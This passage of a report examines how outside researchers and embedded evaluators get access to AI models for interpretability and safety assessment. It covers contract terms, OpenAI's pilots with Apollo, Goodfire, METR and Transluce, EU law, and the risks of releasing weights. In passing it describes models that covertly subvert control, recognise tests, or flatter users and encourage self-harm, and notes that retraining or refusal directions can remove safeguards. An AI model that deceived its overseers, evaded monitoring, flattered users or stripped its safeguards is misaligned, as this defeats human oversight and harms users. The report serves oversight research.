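Averaging also changes which features stand out. A feature that adds 10 units along its direction at one token in 500 contributes only 0.02 to the average, while one that adds 2 units at every token contributes 2. The method should therefore be better at finding qualities that persist through a whole answer than at finding particular words.

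In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant answered 95 instead of 88. The most active features in the ordinary autoencoder were about arithmetic, digits and number systems. The most active turn-averaged feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an auditor would want to know.

The researchers trained both autoencoders on the middle layer of Qwen, using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared their features on two tests. For coverage, it judged which set of features described a turn more completely, and it chose the turn-averaged features 77% of the time. For discrimination, it used each set to pick out the right turn from a group of ten. It picked correctly 74% of the time with the turn-averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones.

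This is roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic. Ordinary features often correspond to specific words or phrases in a turn, so they make the turn easy to identify but don't describe it well. An auditor could use the turn-averaged features to decide which conversations to read, then use the ordinary ones to find the relevant sentence. The improvement also held for turns 150 times longer than the training average, which matters because agents can produce very long turns.

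The coverage result depends on one language model's preferences, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the collection's results as preliminary. But anyone can download Qwen and test the method, whereas outsiders cannot test Anthropic's result for Sonnet 4.5 this way. Hanna and Piotrowski, the fellows who developed Anthropic's public circuit-tracing code, also worked on open models. Fellowships like these teach outsiders a lab's methods and produce tools that others can use, but these two projects did not give the public a new way to check claims about Claude.

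### Contract work

Labs also hire outside organisations to test models, usually before release. OpenAI published excerpts from some of these contracts in November 2025, and they show how much control a developer can keep.

One excerpt lets an assessor use its work in research publications if the use is not commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, and anything the assessor created or discovered by using that model. If an assessor found a serious fault in a model and OpenAI then cancelled the release, the assessor would need permission to publish the finding.

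The terms of the agreement can be confidential too, which makes it hard for an assessor to explain why a report leaves something out. Another, less restrictive excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers include results from publicly available versions of OpenAI's technology in non-commercial publications.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several assessors have published reports after this review. OpenAI offers to pay all assessors, in money or in credit for using its models, though some decline. Payment doesn't depend on the result, but an assessor that wants more work has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

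Some contracts involve reviewing experiments instead of running them. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It asked outsiders to review the methods and results, because few organisations other than the major labs have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat work on that scale. OpenAI published which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Reviewers can catch a badly designed experiment, but they still depend on the developer's data.

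### Government institutes

OpenAI also works with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. A government body doesn't depend on a lab's fees, and it can pass sensitive findings to officials without publishing them.

The UK institute's access may not include activations. When it measured evaluation awareness in two versions of Claude, it relied on what the models wrote. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no white-box pilot on a closed model by any outside evaluator, public or private.

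### The September pledges

In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies called for pacing the development of the most advanced AI and described embedded evaluators as the first step, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Embedded evaluators come from an outside organisation and work inside the developer, with access like an employee's. Anthropic pledged to bring in such evaluators, and Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12.

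*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argued for placing outside evaluators inside labs. Outsiders usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. But a developer may use a model internally long before then, and some of the worst risks could arise during that period. The Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every running copy of a model. Evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes that it is being tested, is a further problem.

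GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on September 21, makes a similar case. It also argues that embedding lets evaluators see more under stronger security controls. Evaluators who work on the developer's premises, for instance, don't need a copy of the weights.

The next day OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessments, summarised in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The principles centre on safety claims, which are specific statements about a model that can be tested against evidence. A safety case combines these claims into an argument that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the argument, whether staff followed the conditions it sets, and whether training rewards deception.

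OpenAI proposed grey-box access for tests of its safeguards. The principles would give labs time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, and would let labs request redactions. A delay makes sense when a report describes a way around a safeguard still in use, but it also means the public may learn of a fault only after it no longer matters.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR measures what AI systems can do on their own and how well developers control them. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, studies how AI models behave and builds tools for doing so.

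Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the work at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The last column of the table shows what each organisation's listed access includes.

| Organisation | What it is assessing | Access | Publication | Activations listed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, some researchers | Two public reports | No |
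| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, and how to correct faults | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own platform | Findings as the work progresses, but mainly for OpenAI's staff | Yes |
| METR | Misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed | Checkpoints from one training run, transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | No |
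| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected internal tests, transcripts, safety documents | One public report, without results on internal-only models | No |

OpenAI says assessors may receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and model checkpoints. Someone with a checkpoint's weights and suitable software could read its activations. But METR's terms refer to sampling from checkpoints, which means generating text with them. A developer can allow that without revealing any weights or activations.

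METR has the broadest freedom to choose what to investigate, and sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Its first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR and OpenAI have a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, which would cover the monitors meant to catch misbehaviour.

### Goodfire's unusual role

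Of the four, OpenAI describes only Goodfire's work as interpretability. Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and analyse models' internals to help staff monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment.

This could be very useful. If a model starts to represent its tests as something to cheat on, a probe might detect this before the model's answers change, and the staff it alerts can alter the training. But the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so this is closer to consultancy than to an audit, and Mowshowitz says it looks a lot like contract work.

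Goodfire's business relationship with OpenAI also complicates its position as an assessor. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale, according to Mowshowitz's account of the reporting. OpenAI's rival Anthropic is an existing investor in Goodfire. Goodfire's findings may still be right, but readers would have more reason to trust them if a second group could repeat the analysis.

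Under the current agreements, the organisation that works on activations reports mainly to OpenAI, while the access listed for the other three does not include activations. The omission is particularly notable for Transluce, which showed in 2025 that a circuit made of neurons could be both small and faithful. Transluce is allowed to use some of its own tools during the pilot, but its terms do not specify that these include tools for reading activations.

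Apollo Research has also argued for deeper access than its pilot appears to provide. A summary in its *All Governances Papers* concludes that outside evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access, because models can recognise tests. One claim Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that people could detect the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion. Assessors can test part of this claim by reading what the model writes, but they would need its activations to look for reasoning it does not write down.

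### Transluce's terms

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December 2026, reviewing the scope and quality of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models after their main training.

Transluce's researchers will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw reasoning. They will also see selected non-public tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents that support OpenAI's safety cases. They can request more access during the work, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions.

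Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must also approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes there.

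The restriction on internal-only models leaves a large gap in public reporting, because early internal use is one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. Suppose OpenAI's tests catch nearly all deception in its released models but miss half of it in a newer internal one. The public report could include only the reassuring result for the released models. The committee would have both results and could press OpenAI to act, but outsiders could not judge whether its response was adequate.

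Transluce says its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". It describes the pilot as a first step and intends to do a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027, though the two sides have not settled the details.

### Apollo's terms

Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, and whether it has occurred during internal use.

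OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects what readers are able to check. It has also secured the right to describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which is a considerable improvement on contracts whose terms are confidential.

The rules for conversations with staff are stricter. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo would need a statement from OpenAI or other evidence, such as the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours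 and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company delay findings that depend on what its employees know.

### Is this what Altman promised?

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but several researchers told NPR that the pilots fall well short of it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work.

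Korbak, after losing his job at OpenAI, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. He argued that embedded auditing will achieve its aims only if auditors really have employee-level access, rather than being hired for a specific job. Mowshowitz also concludes that the pilots do not meet Altman's commitment, but he welcomes them because OpenAI undertook them voluntarily and chose credible partners. He notes that OpenAI presents them as fulfilling a different set of commitments, the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

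OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. It expects to deepen these relationships over time and to share what it learns with the industry. It also says that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can get official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance in assessing key safety claims.

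Labs have good reasons to limit some of what outsiders can see. Internal messages contain personal information and trade secrets unrelated to safety, and a narrow task can produce a clearer report than six weeks of permission to look at everything. These reasons support particular restrictions, such as keeping assessors out of conversations about staff pay. They are less convincing as reasons to keep every assessor out of Slack, or to describe the resulting access as a step towards what employees have.

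In interpretability research, access to a lab's staff matters almost as much as access to a model's activations. An outsider with the weights can find a strange feature, but someone who trained the model may know that it appeared after a certain batch of data. Von Arx similarly told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate concerns. Transluce's terms include a route for escalation, but neither its six-week visit nor Apollo's four months is continuous. OpenAI could get closer to GovAI's standard by following the pilots with permanent arrangements.

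Anthropic pledged to provide employee-level access before Altman did, and its pledge helped prompt his. In November, METR, an outside evaluator, published a report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development. NPR cites the report as an example of what outside evaluators had achieved before OpenAI's embedded programme. NPR gives no terms for an embedded programme at Anthropic, so its reporting offers no basis for saying that Anthropic has kept its promise better than OpenAI has.

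### What the law requires

All of these arrangements are voluntary. European law comes closest to requiring white-box access, but only regulators can demand it, so a university researcher who wants to run a probe on Claude has no legal right to that access. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a company that refuses.

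The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, calls for outside evaluations of the riskiest models in many cases. It requires "appropriate" access, which leaves room for disagreement about whether evaluators should see activations. The code is more specific about monitoring after release, when it calls for companies to give suitable outside evaluators free access to their most capable versions, the versions with the fewest safeguards, and the models' written reasoning where available. That would support much of what Transluce is doing, but a developer could provide all of this without revealing any activations.

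Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare what each developer allowed, including whether outsiders could examine its models' activations.

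## How open weights change who takes part

Anyone can download the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, run whatever experiments their hardware allows and publish the results without negotiating with OpenAI. Transluce's staff, by contrast, need OpenAI's approval to join the six-week pilot, and OpenAI can ask for redactions before they publish. Some developers make people accept a licence or request an access token before downloading a model, but these steps don't bind researchers to confidentiality or let the developer block publication.

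A download also lets other people repeat the work on the same network, even if the developer later changes or withdraws the model. For example, inneratom-ai could answer Goodfire's claims about neurons with data from 23 models because all of them were public. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models, as companies now offer them, are generally unsuitable for interpretability research.

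Researchers can also use open models to extend a lab's finding. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) adapted Anthropic's lens to two networks that run the same layers repeatedly. Both had a workspace like the one in Claude, though the two designs differed in how researchers could access it.

### Discoveries from outside the leading labs

Three of the field's best-known results came from people at universities and small organisations, using models that anyone could download.

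In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and two other academics traced factual recall to the early and middle MLPs of GPT-2 XL. They then changed single facts by editing an MLP's weights, so that the model would, for instance, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) counts this kind of editing among the relatively few interpretability results that have led to a tested practical method. Because the model was public, Zhang and Nanda could later repeat the tracing experiment and test how robust it was.

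Researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit, and the University of California, Berkeley, found the circuit GPT-2 small uses to choose names. Their study showed that people could explain most of how a real language model does a task. Other researchers now use the study's sentences as a standard test, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used them to measure NDIF's speed.

In 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and four co-authors, none of them at a leading lab, trained sparse autoencoders on small Pythia models. The features the autoencoders found were easier to interpret than single neurons, and the researchers used them to trace the causes of a model's answers on the same name-choosing task. Their paper appeared a few weeks before Anthropic published similar results for a one-layer model. Barez and colleagues credit the paper, along with Anthropic's later work on a commercial Claude model, with making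 it possible to extract features from models with billions of parameters.

The field has grown quickly since then. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, a 3.7-fold increase. It suggests there could be 300 to 500 a year by 2027.

Open weights matter most for experiments that test causes. *Modelpedia* (2026) used a language model to extract 1,026 findings about AI models from 2024 and 2025 papers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. It classed a finding as interventional if the researchers had changed something in the model, and as correlational if they had only measured and compared. Most of the interventional findings came from open models. But most findings about open models were also correlational, so many researchers who could have run a causal experiment did not. These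 results are approximate, because the catalogue covers only the roughly 15% of papers that an automatic filter ranked most relevant, and another language model checked the extracted findings.

### The models people choose to study

Researchers often study small models even when they could download large ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers on the internals of open transformers, taken from the references of a 2024 survey. For each paper, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%. The largest model scored under 40% in 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, when Meta released its first Llama models, even though stronger open models existed.

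They conclude that a lack of capable models cannot fully explain this, and that engineering and infrastructure problems, such as splitting a very large model over several machines, may also contribute.

They also found that in 2019 and 2020, the median open model that developers released was 2.7 times as large as the median model that researchers studied. By 2024 it was 10.3 times as large, though the ratio ranged from 4.8 to 67.7 in the years between.

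This is good evidence that research lagged behind the available models, but weaker evidence that researchers were unable to study them. A researcher testing a new method may prefer GPT-2 because others have already published circuits in it. The papers also come from a single survey's reference list, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues were introducing a service meant to solve the problem they describe.

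Their data end in 2024, and newer counts measure different things. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviewed research up to July 2025 on how language models represent syntax. BERT, which Google released in 2018, accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants for 58%. The review includes many older papers, so these shares do not show which models researchers were choosing in 2025. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, from May 2026, still lists small models and simplified tasks among the field's weaknesses but does not count how often they are used.

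Some outsiders now work at a much larger scale. Lederman and Mahowald, a philosopher and a linguist, ran their injected-thought experiments on models with 235 billion and 405 billion parameters.

### Computing, skill and training data

Public money pays for some of the computing that academics need. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds NDIF's free service. NDIF runs on computers at a national supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, and works with a consortium of 63 universities and colleges to build its community of users.

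NDIF also draws on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a wider programme that gives researchers and students access to computing, data and models. NAIRR has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students since 2024, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. The projects featured there include identifying crop pests and planning cancer treatment, so only part of this support goes to studying the inside of models.

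Free computing for experiments does not cover all research costs. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) calls the cost of training sparse autoencoders, and of paying for a closed model to describe their features, a barrier, particularly at universities. Sharing trained autoencoders reduces this barrier. Neuronpedia hosts autoencoders from Google DeepMind and Alibaba, as well as ones trained and uploaded by individuals such as David Chanin, who contributed sets for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3.

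Researchers also need skill. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* says that people outside the field rarely use its methods because they often lack the necessary knowledge of model internals and specialised software. Courses help. Callum McDougall wrote an NNsight tutorial for ARENA, a training programme in AI safety research whose materials are public. NSF is also discussing regional hubs that would combine computing with hands-on teaching.

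A course can teach someone to patch an activation more easily than it can teach them which questions are worth asking, or how to notice that a surprising result came from reading a filler token. Newcomers usually learn these things from a more experienced researcher who reviews their work. More computing power does not directly increase the number of researchers who can provide these reviews.

Some questions can't be answered with the finished weights alone. Suppose a researcher finds a circuit in one model and wants to know whether training reliably produces it or whether it arose by chance. The best test is to train the model again from different random starting values and look for the circuit in each copy. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges that the developers of most models do not release such copies or checkpoints saved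 during training. It names Pythia and OLMo 2 as options for researchers who need more than a single finished model.

Researchers need the training data to study where a model's knowledge came from. Ai2 describes researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins who used its fully open Olmo models to study demographic bias in clinical applications. They also checked whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on. With the weights alone, they could have asked the model for its cutoff date and tested its knowledge, but they couldn't have compared the answers with the documents it was trained on. Ai2 has an interest in promoting full openness, but its argument for it is sound for questions of this kind.

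### AI agents as research labour

If AI agents could do interpretability work, people would need fewer specialised skills to take part. Agents already do the engineering well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The papers' original authors graded the two results and rejected both.

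Some interpretability tasks are narrower and easier to score. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as text in Portuguese, and asked each agent to find the best matching feature for each concept among the 131,072 in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. The agents wrote their own test sentences, saw which features responded, and submitted one feature per concept. The benchmark compares these with features that experts had chosen.

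| What the score measures | Best agent | Agent's score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How prominent the feature is when the concept appears | Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 100 |
| How well it separates the concept from similar text | Kimi K3 | 92.91 | 98.92 |
| How far adding it steers the model towards the concept | Grok 4.6 | 31.47 | 57.75 |
| Average of the three | Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 85.56 |

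Some of the agents' work was careful. When one candidate feature for "cat" responded strongly to sentences about cats, Claude Opus 5 also tested it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". The feature responded to both, so Opus 5 rejected it because it was detecting the letters. But on the Portuguese task, the same agent submitted a feature that had responded more strongly to the English test sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). Tan and colleagues found that agents often misread their own measurements in this way.

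The average score understates the agents' performance a little, because the first measure rewards features as prominent as the experts' choice. GPT-5.6 Sol found a Portuguese feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the experts' feature. The agent's feature still scored only 64 overall, against 95 for the experts', because its activations were weak. Developers have since released stronger models, so agents can probably do better now.

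In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a system of agents that proposes hypotheses about a model, tests them and revises them. The team was led from Zhejiang University and the National University of Singapore. In one test, the system received only the main claims of 16 recent papers and had to design experiments to check them. Three human experts scored it between 83% and 92% on its use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, scored about 9 to 13 points lower.

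The system also produced new results. A model may correctly answer that the 2026 World Cup final was in New Jersey but make mistakes when a prompt says that James believes it was in Los Angeles. It may answer Los Angeles when asked where the final was, or New Jersey when asked what James believes. In Pythia-1B, setting one attention head's output to zero reduced accuracy on questions about beliefs from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on questions about facts stayed at 71%. Zeroing three other heads reduced accuracy on facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%.

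This double dissociation is better evidence of separate mechanisms than a single lesion would be. Zeroing random heads made little difference, which helps rule out general damage as the cause. The system then traced when each ability appeared during training, which it could do only because Pythia's developers had released the model's training checkpoints.

Wang and colleagues still recommend that people set the goals and judge the evidence, partly to safeguard reliability. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that its own agents appeared to agree with human-written explanations, but that this agreement hid problems with the evaluation. Results can vary a lot between runs, and often nobody knows the right answer. An agent that finds the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 small might just be remembering the published paper.

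Agents therefore help most with the engineering that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect keeps people on small models. They help less with choosing a question or interpreting a result, skills newcomers usually learn from a mentor. Agents can also create a new dependence on closed models. The Mechanist team studied open models, but the agents in its case studies ran on Claude Opus 4.7. Kimi K3's score suggests that an open-weight model could do some of this work instead.

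### Depending on whoever releases the weights

Researchers can study open models without a developer's permission, but they depend on developers continuing to release weights. Few organisations can afford to train a large model, and the strongest open ones now come from China. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models using downloads, modified versions, market share and performance. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead.

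Researchers in many fields now work with open-weight models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific papers for ones that used language models as tools or studied them. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used several families of models, 62.1% included Alibaba's Qwen. Meta's Llama appeared in 41.3%, down from 58.7% in 2024.

The shift is uneven. Among 2026 papers that used only one model family, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of those with authors at Chinese institutions chose a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Both groups chose other open models at about the same rate, 15.0% and 18.5%. These figures cover all of science, and interpretability researchers have more reason than most to use open models, wherever they work.

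Chinese teams also depend on foreign releases. Tan and colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, ran their benchmark on a Google model with Google's published autoencoders.

Releases can stop for commercial reasons. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes 2025 as the year Llama ended and Qwen replaced it as the default choice for many tasks. Researchers can still study Llama 3.1, and what they have learned about it remains true. But without comparable open successors, they can't check whether the same circuits appear in Meta's newer models, and Llama 3.1 falls further behind the frontier each year.

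Governments can also restrict the release of models. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. If the final rules match the draft, models that are already public should be unaffected, but a new release covered by the controls might still need a licence, which the government could delay or refuse.

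Ai2 argues that a strong domestic base of open science matters more as American researchers rely increasingly on models from abroad. A second source of capable open models would protect researchers in any country from the decisions of a single company or government. It would also let them check whether a mechanism appears in models from developers who use different data and training methods.

### The case against releasing weights

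Nobody can take back a model once its weights are public. This protects researchers if the developer changes its mind, but it is also the main argument against releasing weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, but it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

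A company that hosts a model can also filter requests, watch for misuse and ban users. Someone with the weights can turn off any filter that comes with the model, and can retrain it until it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues report that people have already retrained thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. They think enough retraining could undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this harder. Interpretability research can make removing safeguards easier. When researchers find a direction that controls refusal, they learn about how the model works, but other people can use the same finding to remove the refusals.

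This is an argument mainly against the newest open models. They trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so they may soon acquire any dangerous ability that closed models have. The argument has little force against GPT-2 or Pythia, which can do little harm. The newest open models are also the ones from which outsiders could learn the most about the frontier. Casper and colleagues recognise this benefit, and note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

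One response is to remove dangerous material from the training data. Retraining can fairly easily stop a model from refusing requests, but to undo filtering it has to teach the model things it never learned. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about topics related to biological risks. One filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

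The evidence is mixed, however. Another study found filtering ineffective with gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work better for whole areas of science than for tendencies such as toxicity. It may also work poorly for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

**Staged release** means giving people partial access first and publishing the weights later, if at all. The developer can look for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still has control. This would help with a fault like GPT-4o's, which outside testers found after release. But it makes researchers wait for the weights, and it doesn't protect against misuse that begins only after they are published.

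Under hosted access, the arrangement NDIF uses, the host can stop an experiment, block a user or withdraw the model. Researchers therefore need permission again, and they can repeat each other's results only while the host keeps the model running.

The best compromise depends on the research. Filtering virology out of a model's training data doesn't affect research on how the model plans a rhyme, so that work can use published weights. But research on how a model represents dangerous knowledge requires a model that has that knowledge, and giving vetted users hosted access to it is easier to defend than offering it as a public download.
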